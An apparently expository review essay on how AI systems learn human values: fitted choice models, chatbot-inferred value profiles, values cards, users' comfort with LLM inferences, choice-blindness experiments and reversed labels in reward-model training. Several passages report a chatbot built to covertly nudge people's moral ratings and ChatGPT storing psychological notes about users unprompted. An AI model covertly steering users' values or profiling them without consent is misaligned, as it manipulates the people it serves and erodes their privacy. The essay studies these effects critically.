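A small example shows why such a person can be easy to predict. Suppose she gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents. Patients with zero, one and two dependents then score 0, 2 and 2, and the best-fitting straight line through those scores rises by 1 point per dependent. If two patients differ only in that one has a dependent and the other has none, her rule and the line both pick the patient with the dependent. They can disagree in closer cases. If a patient with one dependent is ahead by half a point on waiting time and the other patient has two dependents, she would choose the one who has waited longer, but the line puts the other patient ahead by half a point. If few pairs are that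 close, the linear model will predict nearly all her choices. But its graph shows a second dependent counting as much as the first, and she might reject that at a glance.

Like other self-reports, the interviews may be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues note that people often confused how they had decided with how they thought one should decide. Many also said that assigning weights best described their method, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. But people's choices also provide evidence for shortcuts. When Morris and colleagues fitted several methods to choices of homes and films, 60% of people were using something simpler than the full weighted sum.

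Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such shortcuts. It first converts each feature into a score using a curve, and then adds up the scores. One version then turns the difference between two patients' totals into a probability, using the same formula as for Ruth's flats. The total for a patient with features a1, a2, ... is:

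S = h1(a1) + h2(a2) + ...

If each curve h is a straight line, this is the ordinary weighted sum. But a curve can also jump at a threshold or go flat, as long as it never changes direction, and one feature can alter the curves for the others. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few general rules of consistent choice. One is that the order in which the patients appear should not matter. Another is that the effect of changing two features together should follow from the effects of changing each separately, except where one feature alters how the others count.

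The researchers tested the model on kidney choices by 55 real people from two studies, fitting it to 70% of each person's choices and predicting the rest. It was right 90% of the time in both studies, while an ordinary linear model was right 90% of the time in one and 89% in the other. The advantage was larger (89% against 85%) for five simulated choosers that the researchers had programmed to use shortcuts.

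For real people, the curves barely improved prediction, but they could change the description considerably. One participant's linear model correctly identified dependents and alcohol consumption as the most important features and predicted 76% of the choices, compared with 78% for the curves. In the curves, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. A person could reasonably accept one of these descriptions and reject the other, even though they are almost equally accurate. Whether people do this is unknown, because Cousins and colleagues have not yet shown participants their curves.

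People may also recognize a shortcut as their own and not want anyone to copy it. In an earlier version of the paper, Cousins and colleagues (2025) give the examples of shortcuts people take when tired and biases caused by a question's wording. They suggest finding these in the fitted model and replacing them with a rule the user specifies. R2 would presumably approve of this, since he preferred his rules to his answers.

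### The same question on another day

R2's distrust of his answers raises the question of how much a person's answers vary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, for 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the order of the patients and features varied so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition. Cousins and colleagues later used the choices from this study.

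The larger of two studies had 52 people in the analysis and six repeated pairs. A person's usual answer to a pair is the one she gave more often, so the lowest possible rate of giving it is 50%. Three of the pairs were easy. Nearly everyone agreed on them, and people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, who gave their usual answer 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, one pair divided participants as much, and they gave their usual answer to it 90% of the time.

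Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one of the hard pairs, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They changed their answers most when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes it harder to infer values, because close decisions are also the most informative about a person's exact weights. For example, the rental site could calculate Ruth's 75 euros only because she sometimes took the cheaper flat and sometimes the closer one.

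Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time. Sixty choices are too few to determine a model exactly, so even a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule reached only 88%. Models of different people agreed 73 to 75% of the time. The small gap between that and 80% understates how much more people resemble their earlier selves than they resemble strangers. The researchers used all of a person's sessions to compare her with others but only single sessions to compare her with herself, and models fitted to less data disagree more by chance.

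People sometimes change their answers because they have thought more about the question. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. A system that averaged this person's early and late answers would give working hours a weight the person never held.

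Random wavering can't fully explain R2's answers, though. A fixed formula predicted 90% of them, so they were fairly regular, and they regularly departed from his rules. He may have been rejecting a real tendency in how he judged cases. Or the points he assigned may have expressed his principles poorly, in which case better-chosen points would have predicted more of his answers. We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone which explanation is right, and the two models differed by only seven answers out of 50.

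### Priorities that concern the whole policy

R2's preference for principles may also be justified because some priorities cannot be expressed in a choice between two cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example in which a policy must give something to either person a or person b in each of two equally likely situations. Suppose a woman mainly wants the policy to treat the two equally, but also slightly prefers a, who is family. If someone asks her only about the first situation, equality doesn't favor either person, because it depends on who benefits in the second, so she chooses a based on her slight preference. She chooses a in the second situation for the same reason. A model can fit both answers perfectly by inferring that she cares only about family. It would then give everything to a, which is close to the worst possible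 policy by her own standards.

Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal how much weight a priority of this kind has. The food study partly avoided this problem by telling participants how many donations each organization had received in the past three months, so they could favor one that had been left out. Participants still couldn't say in any single choice how evenly they wanted the charity to distribute food overall, but they could consider that when they wrote rules.

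A choice between two cases also doesn't show whether the person was torn. Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen of the interviews contained at least one. One interviewee chose a patient but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A fitted model treats that choice like any other. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were torn or indifferent considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their weights.

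They propose asking people for their priorities first, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. Participants in the food study had supplied both, but each had to choose between the model learned from their choices and the one built from their own rules.

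## Chatbot logs: people reading an AI's account of their values

Many people tell chatbots about their day, but few will answer 50 questions about donated food so that a program can learn their values. A language model can estimate what people care about from what they mention in these chats, such as what they had for lunch, who annoyed them and what they are putting off. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied how people react to reading such an estimate. Twenty people chatted with a bot for one to seven weeks, and each then spent two hours examining what AI had inferred from the conversations.

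### From small talk to a chart

The bot, called Day, had instructions to act like a curious friend, and none of them concerned values. Participants had to talk to it at least eight times, for five minutes or more. On average they spent 3.3 hours and sent 159 messages. They also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values with three items each. Each item describes someone ("It is important to her to be wealthy"), and participants rate how much they resemble that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then read each participant's chats and answered all 57 items on the participant's behalf, giving a reason for each answer.

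In the interview, participants explored a map of the topics a model had extracted from their chats. For each of five questions, such as what the wealthy owe to society, they then read four unlabeled answers that AI had written as if it were them, and rated how much each one was like them, again from 1 to 6. Answers based on the chats averaged about 4.8. Answers based only on the person's 19 questionnaire scores did nearly as well, at 4.6, while answers from a random profile averaged 3.6 and answers designed to contradict the person averaged 2.6. These ratings mix opinion with tone, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge, so an answer could score well by imitating how someone writes even if it misstated their values.

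Finally, participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

Some of those five had good reasons to doubt their questionnaires. One realized she had misread several items. A Korean participant said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that if she retook the questionnaire she might give more opinionated answers, as the AI had. Another thought the AI had done best on items where his own answer was "it depends". Participants chose between the charts before they read the AI's reasoning, so the reasoning can't have swayed their choice, though it may have influenced how they explained it.

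By the end, 13 of the 20 people agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. But only five preferred the AI's chart of their values, so at least eight of the 13 must have preferred their own chart.

### How closely the scores agreed

The model's answers matched the participants' exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, though two answers chosen at random on the six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time. Across the 19 values, the correlation between the two sets of rankings was about 0.58.

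The model could also get close to a participant's answers by predicting the values nearly everyone says they hold. For freedom of thought, 75% of its answers were within one point of the participant's. But kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.01. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

The model tended to score people too high on self-direction, the freedom to think and act for oneself, and too low on tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that it learned this tendency from its training data. The conversations may have contributed too, since only 6% of the extracted topics concerned culture, and the model sometimes treated silence about a subject as a lack of interest in it.

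### What people objected to, and what won them over

One participant rated himself 5 on wanting to be wealthy, but the model rated him 2. Its evidence included a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. "It feels super forced," he said. Another participant rated himself 6 on caring about nature, and the model rated him 2. He had talked to Day about meditation and was surprised that the model hadn't connected it with caring about nature.

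People also objected when the model identified a real tendency but exaggerated it. A woman had told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She had given herself a 3 because she doesn't much care what others think of her. The model had treated feeling ashamed as worrying about one's reputation. Another participant enjoyed provoking the bot to see how it would react, and the model inferred that he wanted power over people. He thought the explanation sounded like him, but he rejected the model's score of 5 and kept his own 2.

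Culture caused problems for both the AI and the questionnaire. An Italian participant thought the AI's Italian slang sounded fake. A Korean-literature student struggled with a questionnaire item about wanting her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

The model's answer to the same item convinced another participant, who had never discussed national security with Day. It gave him a 5, matching his own score, based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was especially impressed that it had not chosen 6, which he took to mean that it knew he was not blindly patriotic. Others liked seeing connections they had not noticed between parts of their lives, or explanations that drew on specific things they had said.

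But going from strategy games to national security is much the same kind of leap as going from a kebab to wealth. One obvious difference is that this time the model's score agreed with the participant's. People may judge an explanation partly by whether they already accept its conclusion. If so, their praise for the reasoning is weak evidence that it is sound.

### Discovery or deference

Some participants did revise their view of themselves on the spot when they read the model's reasons. In a follow-up paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) call this automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgment, and report that several participants noticed it in themselves as it was happening.

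The clearest example is P6, a doctoral student. He had given himself 5 for wanting his country to be secure, and the model gave him 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. Its explanation, written in his voice, was that he didn't really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. This looks like deference, because the chats contained no evidence either way. He may still have learned something, but it would have come from reconsidering the question himself rather than from anything the model had found.

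P6 also came to think that a wish to be rich had come through in his messages about choosing to do a PhD. This is a better candidate for discovery, since it rests on things he had said. But he had preferred his own chart when the charts were unlabeled, and only later conceded that the model sometimes captured his real position better than he had. Something other than the scores must have persuaded him, most likely the written reasoning.

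Other revisions involved neither discovery nor deference. Some people found that they had misread an item and corrected that mistake. One woman had given herself 5 for caring about nature and got 2 from the model. She still cared a lot, but she considered the 2 fair as a description of her behavior because she was doing little about it.

An experiment could help show whether people are learning about their values or just deferring to the model. The researchers could have the model write equally fluent reasons for a score it had not inferred, and show these to half the participants. In P6's case, some people in his position would read an argument that they care little about national security, and others would read an argument from the same chats that they care a great deal. If people move toward whichever score they are shown, they are deferring, but if they move only toward the score the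 model inferred, the evidence in the chats is probably persuading them. Yun and colleagues showed participants inverted charts, but without supporting arguments. An experiment on kidney allocation has since tested whether people accept random profiles.

Another test would use evidence from before the interview that the model never saw, such as the person's spending or ratings by close friends. If the revised score fits this evidence better than the original score does, the revision is probably a discovery. The evidence has to come from before the interview because reading the model's account could change what a person does next.

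Checking whether the new self-image lasts isn't enough either, because the effects of persuasion can last too. The follow-up by Yun and colleagues calls for a study of at least a year to see whether people's AI-influenced views of themselves settle down or drift into an echo chamber. But the lasting changes reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) came from a bot instructed to nudge people's moral ratings in a set direction. It asked for their reasons, offered a comparison and invited a minor adjustment, but was never to tell them outright to raise or lower a rating. People who changed their ratings this way could easily feel that they had reached the new ones on their own.

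Yun and colleagues point out that a chart of someone's values assumes she has a stable self for AI to uncover, when the conversation may be partly creating that self. One participant was chatting during exam stress and another during a period of social anxiety. If they accept charts based on those weeks, they may start to treat a passing mood as part of who they are.

### Statements that people edit and approve

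A system can also ask people about their values and let them correct what it writes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) did this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about how the chatbot should respond.

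To get past slogans, the interviewer asked people what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of those things. These details distinguish values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty may pay attention to doubts about her own evidence, while another pays attention to how a listener could misread him. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied.

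Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People whose first message sounded like a political slogan were as satisfied as the rest. The system also merged similar cards from different people, and 95% said the merged card represented them well.

These figures are much higher than the 5 in 20 who preferred the AI's chart in the study with Day, but the two measure different things. Klingefjord and colleagues gave people no rival statement to choose, and people had helped write the one they approved. A values card is also flattering by design, since it lists only what a person wants to honor or cherish and leaves out motives such as wanting expensive things. And because 95% were content with a card that the system had merged with other people's, approval doesn't show that the fine details were right. As with Ruth's figure, a stricter test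 would ask people to pick their own card from several similar ones.

Editing brings the cards closer to endorsement than the charts are. Participants knew the question was how a chatbot should treat someone, so they were approving a guide to action as well as a description of themselves. However, the interview may have changed what they wanted to say. One participant began by calling abortion murder and telling the girl not to have one. If someone like that approves a card about faith and personal reflection, the interviewer may have uncovered the value behind the slogan or talked them into a gentler position.

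The next stage raises the same doubt more strongly. Klingefjord and colleagues combined the cards into a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one value to another means that most participants who considered the pair judged the second to be wiser in a particular context. GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to the other, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. A ranking method found the values with the most support, including indirect support. For example, if B is judged wiser than A and C wiser than B, this counts in C's favor over A. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair.

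Klingefjord and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were convincing. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by also showing stories in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. Thinking a position is fair is also a weaker form of endorsement than adopting the wiser value, since people can accept that they lost a fair vote without changing their minds.

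A more cautious approach is to record only what people say outright. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, analyzed about 308,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude. It inferred the chatbot's values from its responses but, to protect users' privacy, extracted only the values that users stated explicitly. Suppose a user choosing between a resort and a cheap campground for a family reunion mentions costs and says she wants everyone to come and the family to grow closer. The method would record "family bonds", but would not conclude from her mention of costs that she values including poorer relatives. As a result, the study found no human values in 54.9% of the conversations.

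### Accurate but unwelcome

People may agree that an inference is accurate and still not want anyone to use it. After the study with Day, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that the topic map was accurate, but 17 were worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied inferences drawn from people's real ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about their identity, traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each person chose half of the inferences they rated, and the system added the ones it rated most sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. They were mostly more curious than distressed, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

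About 10% of the inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and people wanted to correct these. One participant objected that the system had treated a single request as a habit. Another 7% of the inferences were accurate but uncomfortable. People considered 14% of all accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. For instance, someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Some people accepted accurate inferences as long as they could restrict who used them, a response that a confirmation screen offering only "right" and "wrong" can't record.

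Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.75 for the AI platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. The last figure is the most relevant to endorsement because it concerns decisions that software would make for the user. But it doesn't show that people object to software making decisions for them, since these services were also unfamiliar to them. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about the platform itself acting for its users.

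Users of AI companions have similar complaints. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user often confided in a companion, which inferred that the user wanted a listener more than advice. The user objected, "I do not need him to be a listener." Another said that a companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing, and that correcting it could help. A third wanted the companion to forget a passing mood within a week. An inference based on a mood can be right when the system makes it and wrong a month later, so a user who endorses it once may not endorse it later.

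Many inferences are never checked with the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analyzed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users and found that 52% of the notes contained psychological insights about the user. Most of the notes (84%) were grounded in what the user had said, but the inference from the kebab was grounded in the same way. ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without being asked to.

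## Choice blindness: defending answers one did not give

Some people changed their view of themselves when they read an AI's account of their values, but it was hard to tell whether the account was right. Psychologists have avoided this problem by deliberately showing people false accounts. They secretly replace an answer someone has just given with the opposite one, then ask the person to explain it. Many people do so without complaint. Choice blindness is the failure to report such a switch in one's answer or choice, whether one missed it or noticed and kept quiet. Researchers disagree about which is more common.

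### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the method with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he had hidden a copy of the opposite face behind each photograph, and he handed over the face the participant had just rejected.

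Participants objected in only 13% of the 354 switched trials. Afterward, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the switched photographs. Even counting these claims, participants caught no more than 26% of the switches. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but participants did no better when the two faces looked very different. When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment before revealing it, 84% of the people who had missed every switch said they would have noticed.

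People's reasons for switched choices were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some reasons could only have been about the face they had been handed. For example, one person who had chosen a blond woman claimed to have liked her dark hair. Sincerely giving reasons that cannot have been the real ones is called confabulation. Other reasons could only have been about the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they had been handed looked solemn. Many were too general to fit one face better than the other.

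In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. One clear advantage is that the experimenter knows that a particular person's reason for a particular choice is false, whereas the experiments with stockings and job applicants could show that reasons were false only by comparing groups.

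Johansson and colleagues also suggested, more radically, that people may invent their ordinary explanations too, given that false ones sound just like them. But true and false explanations can sound the same. When nobody interfered with people's choices of homes, the weights they reported closely matched the weights fitted to their choices, which would be surprising if their explanations were usually inventions.

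### Arguing for the opposite view

People might care little about which of two strangers is prettier, so the same research group tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning.

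Participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Two of the three statements had since been reversed, but the ratings were unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email would read that she strongly agreed it should be allowed. The experimenter repeated the position to her ("so you do agree that...") to make sure she had understood it.

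Participants corrected 41% of the reversed answers on the spot. Including reversals where they said only afterward that something had felt wrong, they detected just under half. Sixty-nine percent of participants let at least one of their two reversals stand. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged from transcripts that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants were more likely to correct an answer if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still failed to correct almost a third of the reversed answers that had originally been at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals.

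Many participants may have seen reasons on both sides, with a rating recording how those reasons balanced at one moment. This seems more likely than that they had no real opinions, a conclusion Hall and colleagues are reluctant to draw because the controversies were prominent in the news and people often argued about them coherently. Someone who defends email surveillance by mentioning terrorism may really care about terrorism, even though it can't be why she opposed surveillance a few minutes earlier. If so, her explanation includes something true about her values, although it doesn't explain her original answer.

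### A false political profile

A year later, the group published the closest laboratory counterpart to an inferred profile, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). The researchers approached people in two Swedish cities near the end of the 2010 election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a line from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right. They then rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

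For 113 of them, the experimenter meanwhile filled in a second copy that favored the other side and secretly stuck it over the original. He changed an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked them to explain about four of these. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of participants corrected none. When they corrected an answer, they blamed themselves for misreading the question or marking the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the experimenter.

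The experimenter then laid a colored transparency over the sheet, and he and the participant counted how many answers favored each coalition. Few participants had made enough corrections to bring the total back to their own side, so the score contradicted their original position in 92% of cases. All of these participants accepted the score as their own.

This score resembles the 75 euros the rental site calculated for Ruth. It condenses many answers into one result, is supposed to reflect what the person cares about, and points toward a decision. But the 92% is less remarkable than it sounds, because these people had already let most of the altered answers stand and had watched the experimenter add them up. As Hall and colleagues point out, accepting the score follows logically from that. To reject it, a participant would have had to dispute answers on a sheet she believed she had filled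 in herself.

Accepting the score meant agreeing that it described those answers, which is weaker than endorsing it. The researchers came closer to measuring endorsement when they asked participants again how they would vote. Participants' voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimeters toward the false score on the 100-millimeter line. The shift was 1.7 millimeters in a control group of 47 people, who discussed their real answers and saw their real scores.

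Hall and colleagues describe 48% of participants as open to changing coalitions. This figure includes 10% who switched coalitions, 19% who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, 6% who began undecided and then picked a side, and 12% who were undecided both before and after. So about 29% left the side they had started on, even though 92% had accepted a score that put them on the wrong side.

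Many of the others had accepted the profile as a description without letting it decide their vote. About half of the people whose voting intention didn't change cited their ideological identity or past votes as the reason. Some had still taken the score seriously enough to be relieved when they learned about the trick, including one who said, "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!"

The people who did change their intention are harder to interpret. They may have been persuaded by their own arguments for the other side, in which case the new intention came partly from thinking. But the researchers asked about it before revealing the trick, so nobody knows how many would have kept it once they understood where the score came from. It is hard to call their response endorsement when they didn't yet know that.

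### No such shift in Argentina

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish experiment for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Three trained magicians posed as researchers on political decisions and questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to explain. Yet nobody who named a candidate changed their vote. Some said their feelings about the other party were too strong to switch, and others said the questions had missed what mattered to them politically.

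An online version resembled an AI-written profile more closely. In the group whose answers the program altered, 2,472 people finished the survey. The program moved two of their answers just across the midpoint of the scale, and participants said they wanted to change 45% of these, compared with about 7% of unaltered answers. The website then announced that a complex algorithm had found their opinions to be closer to those of the candidate they did *not* intend to vote for. The researchers included terms such as "machine learning" in the announcement to make it sound scientific. Only 5% of the group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers the program did not alter, a difference that was not statistically significant.

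The two countries' results are not perfectly comparable, because the Swedes marked a position on a line, which picks up small shifts and growing doubts, while the Argentines chose between candidates. Still, if Argentines had switched sides as often as the Swedes did, about six of the 56 people in Buenos Aires would have done so. Argentine politics may explain part of the gap. Its main parties each contained both left- and right-wing factions, so Rieznik and colleagues could not write a questionnaire that divided voters into left and right, as the Swedish one did. Someone who supports a party out of loyalty can accept an unexpected list of policy views without seeing a reason to vote differently.

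The online study can't show how many people believed the algorithm, because Rieznik and colleagues measured acceptance only by whether people changed their votes. A participant who kept their vote may have accepted the profile as accurate and still preferred the same candidate, or may have dismissed the profile as nonsense. A system that learns values would need to distinguish between these two responses.

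### Switched answers in AI training

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people who compare chatbot replies to help train language models would notice if their choice was switched. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 chatbot exchanges and picked the better of two replies in each. On half of these trials, the next page showed a reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked why. In four of these ten trials, the reply shown was the one the person had rejected.

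Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). For example, one person chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. She picked the one about the planet Venus, and the page then showed her the other, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet. She praised that explanation for being specific and accurate.

However, participants drew on their original choice more often than they clearly confabulated. Wu had language models sort the written reasons and then checked their work. In 21% of the switched trials, participants drew on the reply displayed. In 34.5%, they drew on the reply they had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen, so they remembered something about it. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it".

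40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterward. Nine of them had not objected during the task. Wu argues that noticing a switch without objecting makes no difference to a developer, because the wrong label stays in the data just as if the person had missed it.

Wu also measured how much wrong labels damage reward models, which learn to give higher scores to replies people prefer. He reversed some of the labels in a training set and trained reward models on it. Reversing about a sixth of the labels halved the gap in scores between preferred and rejected replies in a small model, while a larger model required reversing about a third. Accuracy, the usual measure, changed little. With 30% of the labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points. With half of them reversed, using the model to select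 the best of up to 64 replies worked no better than choosing at random.

This result matters mainly for checking labels. It doesn't show that real training data contains so many errors, because in ordinary annotation work nobody switches the replies and the platform records the original click. But if labels were reversed for some other reason, asking people to review their past choices one at a time might catch few of the errors, and the rest would not show up in the accuracy figure.

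### Not noticing or not objecting

People who say nothing about a switch may be polite, confused or indifferent. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case that people who stay silent have often noticed the switch. Forty-one people looked at 30 pairs of color photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a beauty contest for pictures. Eight times, the computer then showed them the other photograph for five seconds and asked why they had chosen it. A camera recorded the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

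Participants mentioned the switch in 56% of these trials. After the researchers explained the experiment, participants reviewed all the pairs and marked the ones they thought the computer had switched. They correctly marked 83% of the switches they had not mentioned at the time, and rarely marked a pair that hadn't been switched. The ten participants who had never mentioned a switch recognized the switched pairs as well as everyone else did. Participants' pupils had also widened more in switched trials than in normal ones, whether or not they had mentioned the switch.

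Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. One of the ten was visibly surprised by the first two switches, saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", but still gave reasons for the pictures. Most of the people who mentioned only some of the switches said they had stayed silent earlier because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Some had found the pictures about equally good and were happy to accept either. If these people are typical, many apparent confabulators know they are making up an answer, so they aren't really confabulating.

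The case is weaker for faces, which most earlier experiments had used. In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women, participants mentioned 60% of the switches but later marked only 29% of the ones they hadn't mentioned. This may understate how many they had noticed, because they also marked only 53% of the switches they had mentioned. If they remembered the switches they had silently noticed equally well, and marked unnoticed ones as often as they wrongly marked normal pairs (9% of the time), they would have noticed roughly half of the switches they didn't mention.

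The pupil measurements suggest that participants consciously noticed the changes but don't prove it, since a pupil could respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. Rieznik and colleagues found a similar effect on confidence, which averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers that participants let stand, compared with 80 for unaltered answers in about the same part of the scale. They interpret this as unconscious detection, but it could also mean that people had a conscious doubt too slight to act on.

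Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully carry over to experiments that use magic tricks. A person at a computer can easily assume she pressed the wrong key, whereas someone who points at a photograph and watches the experimenter slide it toward her has less reason to suspect an error and may conclude that her memory is wrong. Eight switches in one session are also more likely to arouse suspicion than three.

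The Swedish group has several replies to the suggestion that people notice the switch but are reluctant to say so. In the moral survey, the experimenters stressed that they would not judge anyone's opinions, and participants could easily correct an answer by saying they had misread the question. During the debriefing, participants had good reason to claim they had noticed, but many seemed genuinely surprised. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) told participants to look out for false outcomes. Some still accepted them despite having permission to object, so politeness can't be the whole explanation.

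Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, investigated how much choice blindness depends on trust in the experimenter. Seventy-seven students chose between faces on a computer and clicked a reason for each choice, such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button was labelled "I chose the other card". The computer switched the face in trials 7, 10 and 14. Between trials 8 and 9, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or made it obvious that he didn't know what he was doing.

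All three groups had rarely reported the first switch, and at about the same rate. At the next one, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last switch, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, so the effect may have been brief. But in two further experiments, which changed people's expectations before the task began, people again reported more switches when the researchers seemed less reliable.

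This result fits several explanations. The students may have started checking the screen more carefully, or felt more comfortable complaining about a system that had already failed. They may also have noticed a mismatch all along but stopped assuming the mistake was theirs. Vogel and colleagues favor something like this last explanation. They suggest that choice blindness occurs when trust in the feedback outweighs signs that something is wrong.

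People therefore often notice a switch without saying so, but this probably doesn't explain every switch they let pass. How much it explains seems to depend on how memorable the options are and how much people trust whoever presents the result.

### What the difference means for Ruth

Suppose ten minutes are worth 150 euros a month to Ruth, but the site's confirmation screen shows 75. If she doesn't notice the error, she needs something to compare the figure with, such as the choices it came from or an estimate she wrote down before seeing it. A larger "no" button won't help her in this case. If she notices but thinks correcting it isn't worth the trouble, the site should make objecting as easy as agreeing. If she notices but assumes the computer's estimate is better than her own, the site should show her how often its estimates are wrong.

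Her "yes" is poor evidence for the figure in all three cases, but her opinion of the figure differs between them. If she missed the error, she sincerely believes the figure is right. If she noticed it but kept quiet, she already disagrees with the figure and may be annoyed when the site shows her the wrong flats. We can't reliably tell these cases apart from the wording of her explanation, because people who notice a switch also make up reasons.

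Another face experiment from the Swedish group gives a rough sense of how little a "yes" can prove. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *The right face at the wrong place*, had 80 people choose between faces by moving a cursor to the one they preferred. When the computer displayed the other face as their choice, they accepted it 77% of the time. When it displayed the right face, they rejected it only 1.6% of the time. Suppose that people responded to inferred values in the same way, and that a site's estimates were right 80% of the time. After a "yes", the chance that the estimate was right would rise only to 84%:

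(0.80 × 0.984) / (0.80 × 0.984 + 0.20 × 0.77) ≈ 0.84

After a "no", it would fall to about 22%. A rejection would be much more informative than an acceptance, because people rarely reject a correct result.

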